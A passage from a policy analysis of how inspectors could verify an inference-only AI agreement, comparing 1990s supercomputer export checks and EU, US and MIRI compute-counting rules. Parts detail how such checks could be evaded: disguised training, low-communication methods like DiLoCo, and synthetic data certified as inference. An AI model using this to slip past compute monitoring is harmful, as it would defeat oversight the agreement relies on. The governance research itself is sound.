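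Russia refused to return 16 of the IBM machines and said it knew nothing about the seventeenth. Vice President Al Gore raised the matter with Moscow without success. The weapons laboratory that held the 16 had time to use them before the two governments agreed to move them to a civilian "open computing center", an agreement reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

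The Commerce Department's licensing officers made the right decision when IBM asked them. The weak point was the earlier step, where the 1996 rule left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian, because the salespeople who had to make that judgement stood to gain from the sale.

### The checks Congress ordered

Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and gave several agencies ten days to object. Commerce also had to visit every such machine after delivery, a check called post-shipment verification, whether or not the machine had a licence.

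Prior notice worked fairly well. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counts 938 notices in the first 13 months. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and required a licence for 101, mostly because the buyer might have military or weapons connections. Commerce approved only 16 of the 101 and denied 6. It returned the other 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales, although some exporters then substituted a less powerful model. Nine of the proposed sales were to buyers of concern who had already received American high-performance computers without a licence, so agencies with access to intelligence found risks that exporters had missed or ignored.

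The visits went less well. The table shows the first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounts for two-thirds of the missing visits. Its government refused all such checks on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when it accepted them under a non-binding arrangement. The arrangement didn't cover the 105 machines already there. Another 82 arrived afterwards without a Chinese certificate naming the user, because Commerce did not publish a rule requiring exporters to obtain one until January 1999. Commerce said trying to visit any of these machines would be futile. Britain, France and Germany also kept American inspectors out, but they carried out checks themselves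 and passed on the results.

Commerce also complained that the visits took staff away from investigations. Its teams usually had two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. It predicted that the task would soon become impossible as computers became cheaper and faster. GAO replied that Commerce could not name a case it had neglected or say when the task would become impossible.

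### Checks on location and checks on use

On a visit, officials looked for the serial number and any sign of an upgrade. They asked who had remote access and noted whether security seemed too strict for an ordinary business. All 104 completed visits had a favourable result, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the sale. On another visit, which was still incomplete, officials found two computers that a distributor had apparently sold on to a military user. Location checks could therefore detect diversion, even in the first year of a small programme. The checks worked wherever the host government allowed them and Commerce had the staff to make the trip.

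There was little checking of how exported supercomputers were used. GAO reported in 1998 that the officials who made the visits had no computer training. Specialists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing. An expert could find out by examining the data inside it, but that would be expensive and intrusive. The safeguard plans allowed for such examinations, but Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed computer logs (though they might have in the past), had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring the safeguard plans to be ultimately the exporter's job.

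GAO repeated in 2000 testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the visits help detect and deter physical diversion but don't verify use. In the title of a 2004 report, GAO said the visits provide "limited assurance" that buyers are using controlled goods properly.

For most of the 1990s nobody tried very hard to check how exported supercomputers were used, so this record doesn't prove that use can't be checked. The continuous supervision in New Delhi and Hong Kong was much stronger than an occasional visit. Goodman and colleagues say there were few examples during the Cold War of countries of concern covertly acquiring and using Western supercomputers, and they judge the policy to have been effective beyond reasonable expectations. But the lack of known misuse shows very little about machines whose logs nobody read.

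### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

With both supercomputers and AI chips, inspectors can find and count hardware more easily than they can tell what it is doing. AI chips may be easier to find. Commerce struggled with 390 computers spread over 19 countries, whereas the MIRI draft would gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Inspectors could stay permanently at a few hundred large sites, which would be closer to the arrangement in New Delhi than to a two-week tour. The problem in the Russian cases would also apply to AI chips. Rules for declared data centres would do nothing about chips acquired outside the system, so an agreement would need good records of who owns the chips before it could rely on checks of their use.

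Use is probably harder to check on AI chips than on supercomputers. A weather model and a simulation of a nuclear explosion are different programs, and an expert who reads the code may be able to tell them apart. Under an inference-only rule, the same approved model and software could answer a customer's question or write a training example for a later model. The safeguard plan's exemption for people who only enter data into an approved program would suit AI services, since no company can vet hundreds of millions of users. But a bank customer can't repurpose a payment system by entering a transaction, whereas someone who types a request to a language model can get almost any kind of text, including code and research plans. Logs of what each machine ran could help if inspectors actually read them and reran some of the work.

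The smaller Cray that India accepted suggests a different approach, limiting what the machine can do. This doesn't require anyone to judge a user's intentions. In 1998, GAO recommended that the government study whether exporters could physically modify computers so that tier 3 buyers couldn't upgrade them. Marsh's proposed retrofit for data centres would also limit the hardware, by stopping chips from training. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a single-processor computer is slower at everything, whereas a retrofit would have to block training and leave inference at full speed.

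An agreement between the United States and China would also differ politically from the supercomputer sales. The United States imposed safeguards as a seller and had the most leverage before delivery, when it could still refuse to sell. Once the IBM machines were at Arzamas-16, it could only negotiate. An agreement with China would cover chips that both countries already own, so neither could threaten to withhold them. But the two countries would inspect each other. The supercomputer sales offer no evidence on how that would work, though it might make inspections easier to accept than the one-sided visits that China refused on grounds of sovereignty.

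The US Commerce Department kept raising its control thresholds for supercomputers because the government was regulating a few sales in a growing market. It never limited how many processors companies could make, or how fast. An AI agreement could avoid much of that pressure by restricting the production of new chips, as Plan A proposes. But as algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering a training threshold rather than raising it, against the wishes of companies that had built their businesses around the old limit.

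## Can inspectors tell inference from training, and what does that leave unchecked?

Inspectors policing the use of an exported supercomputer had to work out what a program was for. Under an inference-only rule, they could start with the narrower question of whether the chips changed any model's parameters. They could look for several physical signs, because training sends far more data between copies of a model than inference does, uses more memory and draws power in a different pattern.

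According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), inspectors must confirm both that an operator's declared work is what the operator says it is and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do both, but many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or stress-tested.

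### Limits on traffic between racks

A modern rack, or cabinet of servers, can hold a complete copy of a large model. Copies have to pool their gradients during training but not during inference, so a limit on the data entering or leaving each rack should block large training runs and leave most services unaffected.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much bandwidth a rack needs for training and for inference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, the rack would have to send and receive the model's gradients at every step. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.3 terabytes, so if a step takes ten seconds, sending and receiving them requires roughly 260 gigabytes per second. For inference, the paper assumes a rack of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes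 per token, the rack needs only 1.4 megabytes per second. A rack limited to that speed would take 11 days to send the gradients from one training step.

They also built a prototype, which MIRI published in July 2026. It had two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, and a monitoring program on both servers recorded the traffic between them.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s on average in one comparison, 2–3 GB/s in the main results |
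| Training that combines updates only every 500 steps | Little or none, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 kB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a cap of 1 MB/s would stop ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time. One of their ordinary runs moved over 10 terabytes between the servers, which would take nearly four months at that speed.

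The second row of the table shows DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the servers combine their changes only occasionally. It reduced total traffic by a factor of about 100, but the monitor still flagged the run because the bursts were far larger than anything in text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't report how much a hard cap would slow such training, and they warn that future methods might need little enough communication to fit under a limit.

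The cap would also need adjustment for legitimate services. Generating one image every two seconds came close to the cap, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded it. One suggested remedy is a server that the inspectors trust, which would check a model's parameters before passing them to the racks.

The prototype is far from a real inspection system. It had four chips and ran small models. Its monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so inspectors would have had to trust the operator's readings. A limit on traffic between servers also can't prevent a small training run inside one server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters, and they acknowledge that the limit may not work against either. However, they estimate that engineers could install a simple software version in only a few weeks,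 and inspectors would see the volume of traffic but none of its content. They report that the engineering company Amodo Design has separately built a prototype that limits traffic with dedicated network processors.

### Network taps and rerunning the work

A network tap copies everything that passes through a cable, so inspectors can check what the data was as well as how much there was. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that would do this without showing the inspectors any customer's text:

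1. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world copy the traffic and calculate a hash of each block. A hash is a short number that changes completely if any bit of the data changes, and nobody can calculate the data from it.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility.
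4. Computers in the facility run the model again on the same inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

If the operator can account for all the outputs this way, and producing them would have used most of the chips' capacity, the chips could have done little else.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of storing a year of records from 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. In their worst case, every token travels in its own 200-byte package, and the records fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of the data centre. Storing only the tokens, at three bytes each, would take about 19 petabytes.

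These are estimates, because nobody has built the device. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas the full data centre would send out 320 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues note that commercial hardware already does similar jobs at 100 gigabits per second or more. Several design questions are still open, including whether to hash whole network packets or only their contents, which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* discusses. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, asks whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time, and suggests an inference-only retrofit as the first demonstration.

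A difficulty with the fourth step is that the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests it is handling together. Without a way to control for this, inspectors could only check that two results were close.

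Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences are almost entirely predictable. Repeated runs matched in every bit when these conditions were the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact parameters
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together.

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra number per forward pass. The operator doesn't have to slow the chips down, whereas an earlier method that made results independent of the number of requests reduced their output by about 20%. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

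Inspectors might not need the same chips to reproduce a model's results. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, and in tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, it reproduced the intermediate results exactly. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which most leading models are. Several such models did give identical results when he reran them on real chips.

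Inspectors need to rerun very few records because they choose them at random. If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records, the chance that k samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 samples, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 6,000 tokens per record, rerunning those samples takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100 at full speed.

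But 0.1% of a large data centre's work is a lot. The 100,000 chips in the example above would generate about 17 trillion tokens a day, so 0.1% is 17 billion tokens. Checking ten times as many samples would give the same 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.01%, and would still take less than half a day on one chip. It seems better to base the sample size on the amount of unexplained work inspectors can tolerate than on a percentage.

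Cankaya tested only inference. The backward pass in training often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although some developers already avoid this. An agreement that permits small training runs, as the MIRI draft does, would need the same kind of check for training to confirm that a declared run was the one that took place.

### Approved models and checks on memory

Recomputation also makes a list of approved models enforceable. Inspectors can store a hash of each approved model's parameters and rerun the sampled work with those parameters. If someone has trained the model further, the results will no longer match. Comparing hashes is routine. Making sure that the chips are running the approved file is technically harder, so the list depends on taps, recomputation or the trusted loading server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest.

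Inspectors can also check what the machines hold in memory. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameters, their gradients and the running averages that guide each update. Inference takes two bytes or fewer per parameter to hold the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 1.6 terabytes for training and at most 200 gigabytes for inference. But a busy inference chip also fills its memory with stored results for the texts it is working on, so inspectors can't tell training from inference by the amount of memory in use.

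Inspectors could instead clear the memory at intervals. They would fill it with random numbers, request the numbers at randomly chosen locations, and time the replies to confirm that the numbers were stored there. The operator would then load only approved models. Training depends on carrying changed parameters from one step to the next, and each wipe would delete them.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a related test for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The chip has to hash a set of data, and its speed indicates whether the data is in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower. These methods are at an early stage. In a first trial, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe a rack, and over 100 terabytes of storage apparently remained unwiped. Frequent inspections would be expensive if every wipe cost a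 rack a day's work.

### Telling workloads apart by power and other signals

Nvidia chips continuously report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these measurements, read once a second, to teach a program to recognise training. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip and work ranging from language models to video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The program classified 98.2% of the runs correctly, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised work.

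The program also flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. If a data centre used 100,000 chips only for inference, checking each chip once would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Inspectors could lower that number by requiring stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real training. So this kind of check looks more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving a violation.

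The readings also come from equipment that the operator controls, and the results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The sensor took 10 million readings per second, and five seconds of readings were enough for a classifier to separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen only the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%.

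The clearest sign of training was the parameter update. During an update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving data rather than calculating, so it draws less power. This signal is especially relevant because parameter changes are what an inference-only rule forbids.

But every training recording in the study included at least one complete update. In a large run with ten-second steps, a five-second recording could miss the update, so inspectors would need to record for longer. The study also covered only one chip, and a real system would need sensors on thousands, probably with inspectors permanently on site.

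### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every form of recomputation needs a place where somebody runs the operator's model on its customers' text. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct, which anyone can check without seeing the private numbers used. The operator would publish a hash of the model's parameters and then prove that a model with that hash produced a given output. The proof would reveal nothing else about the parameters to inspectors.

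The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. With zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 800 seconds on one chip. At that speed, proving everything a commercial service does is not feasible. Proving a random sample is much more practical, since about 30 chips could produce 3,200 proofs a day. But leading models are far larger, and an answer of several thousand tokens takes many passes, so a realistic system would still need much more computing power. Cankaya adds that these proofs, like recomputation, require results that are reproducible bit for bit.

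### Verifying a computation and verifying a use

The most precise of these checks confirm a statement of the form

y = f(w, x)

where w stands for the approved parameters, x for the input and y for the output. If inspectors can confirm this for a large enough random sample, and the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity, they have good evidence that nobody updated any parameters on those chips.

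A later training run is a different calculation, which we can write as

w′ = g(w, y)

Here y is the training data and w′ is the new model. This second calculation may take place in another building or country, or years later, so inspectors learn nothing about the second statement, however well they verify the first.

Researchers who design the checks acknowledge their limits. Cankaya and colleagues say their device would provide evidence of what a data centre did, but that deciding whether the work was allowed is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues write that even a perfectly verified technical rule needs a separate analysis of whether it achieves its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as models gain more from run-time compute. It finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing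 that compute.

Taps at least preserve the text, which the safeguard plans for supercomputers did not require. An automated reviewer in the secure facility could search it for signs of training data, such as sixteen answers to the same question or millions of rewritten web pages. But a user who wants the most common answer may also ask sixteen times, and a publisher may have a good reason to rewrite a million pages. Unless the law limits what operators may produce, the reviewer has no rule to check the text against.

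### What the checks would reveal about each route

**Longer reasoning at run time** doesn't violate a rule that only forbids parameter updates. Recomputation would confirm that an approved model wrote every token, and the records could show that it used 50 million tokens on one task. Inspectors would be able to measure amplification quite well if a rule required it. Without such a requirement, a cyberattack simulation that takes 50 million tokens passes the same checks as a short email.

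The checks are more useful against **reinforcement-learning rollouts**, because the model has to change during the process. The first batch of rollouts comes from an approved model and looks like ordinary use. After one update, the chips need new parameters to generate the next batch. Those parameters aren't on the approved list, and recomputing with the old ones would no longer reproduce the chips' outputs. Traffic limits would also slow the process. The new parameters for a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to reach a server at 1 MB/s. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 650 rounds of rollouts and updates, so the transfers alone would take about four years at that speed. The measures could therefore largely keep monitored chips out of a continuing reinforcement-learning run, even if the updates happened elsewhere. They couldn't stop an operator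 from saving scored answers from a model that never changes.

The checks would reveal almost nothing about synthetic data generation. In the earlier corpus example, each chip generated 500 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 chips would send out 72 kilobytes per second, less than a tenth of the 1 MB/s cap. The model is on the approved list, its parameters stay the same and every sample matches, so the inspectors would correctly certify the entire corpus as inference.

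**Distillation** from ordinary text looks like inference on the teacher's side, since the teacher only answers questions. Inspectors can see the student's training if it runs on monitored chips. Traffic limits could restrict distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the teacher would have to send 400 kilobytes per token instead of two bytes, so a 1 MB/s link could carry only two or three tokens per second. But the published experiments on reasoning traces didn't need these probabilities, so these limits would not affect the form of distillation that has worked best for reasoning.

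How much inspectors would learn about **research agents** depends on the experiments the agents run. A limit on traffic between racks would not catch the half-hour training runs that Chen and colleagues' agents made, because each run used a single H200 chip. A power sensor like Gargiulo and Kulp's might detect them, since it would make 360 five-second recordings of each run, on the same type of chip that they studied. Recomputation could also expose some new inference software, because a faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order and changes the last digits of the results. But it would only show that the operator had started using the kernel. If an agent writes down a better training method without testing it, inspectors would have nothing to detect except a page of text from an approved model.

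For the routes that end in a training run, much therefore depends on finding undeclared chips, which Baker and colleagues include in the inspectors' job along with checking declared ones. If inspectors can account for nearly all large clusters, an operator with a stored corpus has nowhere to train a large model on it while the agreement lasts. Runs below the reporting threshold would remain possible, and some of the distillation results needed only runs of that size.

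Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These need little new technology, and inspectors can use them to investigate purpose more directly than with any chip measurement, since the people who order trillions of tokens of textbook chapters presumably know why they want them. How much inspectors would learn is uncertain, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are to the operator.

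## What should a rule count as training?

Developers often run a lot of inference to generate rollouts or synthetic data before they update a model. Whether that compute counts towards a training threshold can determine whether the update is legal. Governments and researchers have answered this question differently, and some texts don't specify whether it counts.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradients or by other search or learning methods. Their examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Because the definition depends on the result rather than the type of arithmetic, it would cover a search that tried random changes to the parameters and kept the best ones, even though this needs only forward passes.

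It is less clear how much of the computing around an update belongs to the training run. The definitions, the article on training and their notes do not specify whether FLOP spent on rollouts or synthetic data count towards the thresholds. The case for counting rollouts is stronger, because they are the same kind of work as the games that make up most of self-play, and those games should count if self-play is a training run. Synthetic data that another model wrote a year earlier is hard to describe as part of the process that optimises the parameters.

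Inspectors would see the synthetic data even if nobody counted the compute used to generate it. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must hand over all the training code and give inspectors access to all the training data. The draft's research limits also cover the methods used to create frontier models, and it lists data generation among them. Research into better ways of generating a corpus could therefore be restricted, while generating one with known methods might not count towards any limit. Methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting, fall outside that list.

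### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. According to recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, training compute includes compute used for synthetic data generation as well as pre-training and fine-tuning.

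Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute should generally include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. That would include rollouts, although the guidelines' annex on training compute doesn't name them. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it must count the forward passes used to generate that data, including data it later discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

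The European Commission lets developers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be indistinguishable from other public data
- training the teacher model used in distillation, or a reward model that grades answers
- testing that doesn't improve the model
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data.

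So the count includes a teacher model's private output but not the teacher's own training. This broad count applies only to the test for systemic risk, and developers of other general-purpose models count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

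Erben and colleagues, outside experts advising the Commission, had recommended a narrower count. They would include a computation if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second criterion covers rollouts, because each batch comes from the latest version of the model, but not ordinary synthetic data, which a developer can store and use to train other models. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that recital 111 supported a broader count, and the Commission followed the recital.

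Their treatment of distillation is harder to defend. They count a teacher's forward passes as training if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, but not if it learns from reusable text the teacher wrote. Yet a developer could also store and reuse the teacher's probabilities for a fixed text, since those don't depend on the student either. Their rule would leave out distillation on ordinary text, the kind that has worked best for reasoning.

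### American rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model with just under 10²⁶ operations and then used more to fine-tune it, without either step exceeding the threshold.

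One proposal would count fine-tuning as training once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, based on a finding that fine-tuning at 14.4% improved performance by about 2%, a statistically significant gain. That cut-off now looks much too high, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics with an estimated 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model. California's later law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to a reader's comment on MIRI's post explaining its thresholds, that total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the comment is right, the law closes the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos found in the executive order. The comment doesn't mention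 synthetic data, or whether the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning count.

### One update under three counting rules

Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion active parameters that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train before an agreement began. It now updates the model using its own rollouts and examples from a larger teacher:

- The update trains on about 167 billion tokens, which takes 10²³ FLOP.
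- The model writes 1.5 trillion tokens of rollouts, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer trains on about 67 billion of them.
- A teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of examples, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer trains on 100 billion of them.

The table shows which thresholds the update exceeds under each way of counting. One is an EU threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

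| Threshold | Updates only: 10²³ | Updates and rollouts: 4 × 10²³ | Everything generated for the update: 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval needed from 10²² | Exceeded | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| MIRI draft, ban on post-training above 10²³ | Exactly at the limit | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| MIRI draft, ban on any training above 10²⁴ | Not exceeded | Not exceeded | Exceeded |
| EU, systemic risk above 10²⁵ (adding the original 9 × 10²⁴) | Not exceeded (9.1 × 10²⁴) | Not exceeded (9.4 × 10²⁴) | Exceeded (1.02 × 10²⁵) |
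| EU, one-third test for modified models (3 × 10²⁴) | Not exceeded | Not exceeded | Not exceeded |
| Executive Order 14110 and SB 53, 10²⁶ | Not exceeded | Not exceeded | Not exceeded |

The middle column matches Erben and colleagues' method. The last column matches the Commission's method for systemic risk, provided the teacher's examples stay private. If the developer published them, it could leave the 8 × 10²³ FLOP out of its count, and its model would fall back below 10²⁵ FLOP.

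Under the MIRI draft, the developer could make this update with the inspectors' approval if only updates counted as training, but the update would be illegal if rollouts counted too. The result is less certain for a model trained after the agreement began. The draft defines post-training as any training after pre-training, but its notes describe the 10²³ cap as meant for models that already existed. If the notes are right, the update to a newer model would still be legal with approval if rollouts counted, and only the full count would make it illegal.

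The choice matters less in the EU, where exceeding the threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ is only 2% above the threshold.

The developer could comply with the stricter counts by shrinking the update. Keeping the same proportions, it could train on about 42 billion tokens within the 10²³ cap if rollouts counted, and about 14 billion under the full count.

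Counting generation as training would also let inspectors see smaller runs. Each turn of the earlier distillation loop, which needs no report if only training counts, would count as about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and need approval. The developer could fit 7 turns under the 10²³ cap instead of 19.

### The case for counting everything

A rule that counts only the compute used for training updates can miss nearly all of the compute involved. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, so an inspector who counted only the training would have recorded about 0.2% of the total. The gap is smaller for language models, though it widens on harder tasks.

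A full count also fits the reasoning behind MIRI's thresholds. MIRI says it would be gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. Developers can improve data quality with inference compute. If none of that compute counts, a model trained at the limit could become steadily more capable without any change in its official total. Developers would also have a reason to choose methods that need a lot of generation and few updates, even when other methods would work better.

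But a FLOP spent on generation doesn't always add as much capability as a FLOP spent on an update. A full count would include 27 times as many FLOPs for text from a 27-billion-parameter generator as for the same amount of text from a 1-billion-parameter one, although Niklaus and colleagues found the larger generator no better at rewriting web pages. The total would therefore be a poor measure of what the student had learned, even though it recorded the computing fairly.

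### Data made by others

Developers train on a lot of text they didn't generate. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a public dataset made with 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose how much compute they use. Ordinary web pages also contain text written by models, usually without a label. Nobody can work out the FLOP behind text like this, which is a good reason for the Commission's exemption for public data.

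The Commission's wording covers any synthetic data that isn't public, so it appears to include data that a developer buys. Erben and colleagues warn against treating companies that make their own data differently from those that buy it, since both train on it in the same way. They would count neither kind of data. An agreement could instead require sellers to state which model generated the data, how many tokens it generated and how many of those were discarded. The buyer could then estimate the FLOP with the 2N rule. The buyer couldn't do this for a closed model whose size is secret, so inspectors would have to learn the size and do the calculation themselves.

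### Counting the same work twice

Suppose ten developers train models on the teacher's examples from the worked case. If each counts the full 8 × 10²³ FLOP, their combined totals include 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for work the teacher did once. Dividing the compute by ten would create a different problem, because each model's total would depend on how many others used the same data and would fall whenever another model was trained on it.

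When several models are trained on the same generated dataset, how a rule should count the compute used to generate it depends on the rule's purpose. A threshold for a single model is meant to estimate that model's capability, and a student model learns just as much from a dataset whether or not others have used it. Such a rule should therefore count the full amount toward each model. If governments wanted to limit how much computing a country uses for AI development, they should count that compute only once.

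A teacher model may itself have been trained on an earlier teacher's outputs, so a full count of training compute also needs a cutoff. If the developer in the worked case had to include the compute used to train the teacher, even a small distillation run could exceed every limit in the MIRI draft. The Commission avoids this by counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but not the compute used to train it.

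### Missing records

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for the Commission to stop counting the computing used to generate synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture and can't isolate the computing behind the part they do use. Similarly, Erben and colleagues point out that one developer may generate 10 answers to keep one while another generates 100, so the finished dataset doesn't show how much computing went into it.

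This objection is strong for old data but weaker for new data. Jaghouar and colleagues measured how much compute they used for rollouts and published the ratio, and other developers could do the same if they had to. Regulators could accept a rough estimate for data generated before the rules began. The Commission already makes a similar allowance in its other rules for models released before August 2025. If some information about the training data is missing, developers have to disclose and justify the gap, but they don't have to retrain the models.

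Erben and colleagues would also exempt developers from tracking small operations in detail if these total less than 20% of the compute. For Tülu 405B, an open model, training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. Leaving out so little compute would not affect whether a model crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The exemption would need more care under the MIRI draft's 10²³ cap, because a fifth of a run just below the cap is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval on its own.

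Rollouts pose the fewest record-keeping problems because the developer usually runs them itself, for one particular model, and its training software needs their text and scores to calculate the update. There is a good case for counting them as training, including discarded ones, even if a government decides that synthetic data is too difficult to count.

A government that counted generation as training would also have to reconsider the limits. Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ threshold partly by comparison with DeepSeek-V3, and analysts usually estimate a model's training compute from the training passes alone. Keeping the same number after adding generation to the count would make the limit stricter than that comparison suggests.

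### Ordinary logs that become training data

Companies often keep their customers' conversations with a model and may later train on them. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens a day for customers. After a year, the developer picks out 100 billion tokens of especially good answers and trains a new model on them.

Generating the selected answers took 8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the whole year's output took about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. Counting all of it toward the new model's training would be absurd, because the service would have generated those answers for its customers anyway. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to produce the selected ones, and that reason doesn't apply in the same way here.

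Counting only the selected answers seems fairer, but it treats similar data very differently. The teacher's examples in the worked case also came to 100 billion tokens from a model of the same size, but their full count was 8 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times as much, because the developer had generated the text for training and the nine-tenths it discarded counted too. To separate the two cases, inspectors would have to know why the text was generated, which they can't learn from checks on the chips. The MIRI draft's access to training data would help somewhat, because inspectors reviewing a run above 10²² FLOP could ask where each part of the data came from before approving the run, and compare the developer's answer with the service's records.

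## Which limits on inference would narrow these routes, and what would they cost users?

Counting generated text towards a training threshold limits inference only if somebody later trains on the text. A government could also restrict inference directly by controlling which models run, how much text they generate, who uses them and for what. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of seven such limits would narrow the five routes, with token caps split into two kinds.

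| Limit | Longer reasoning | Rollouts | Synthetic data | Distillation | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
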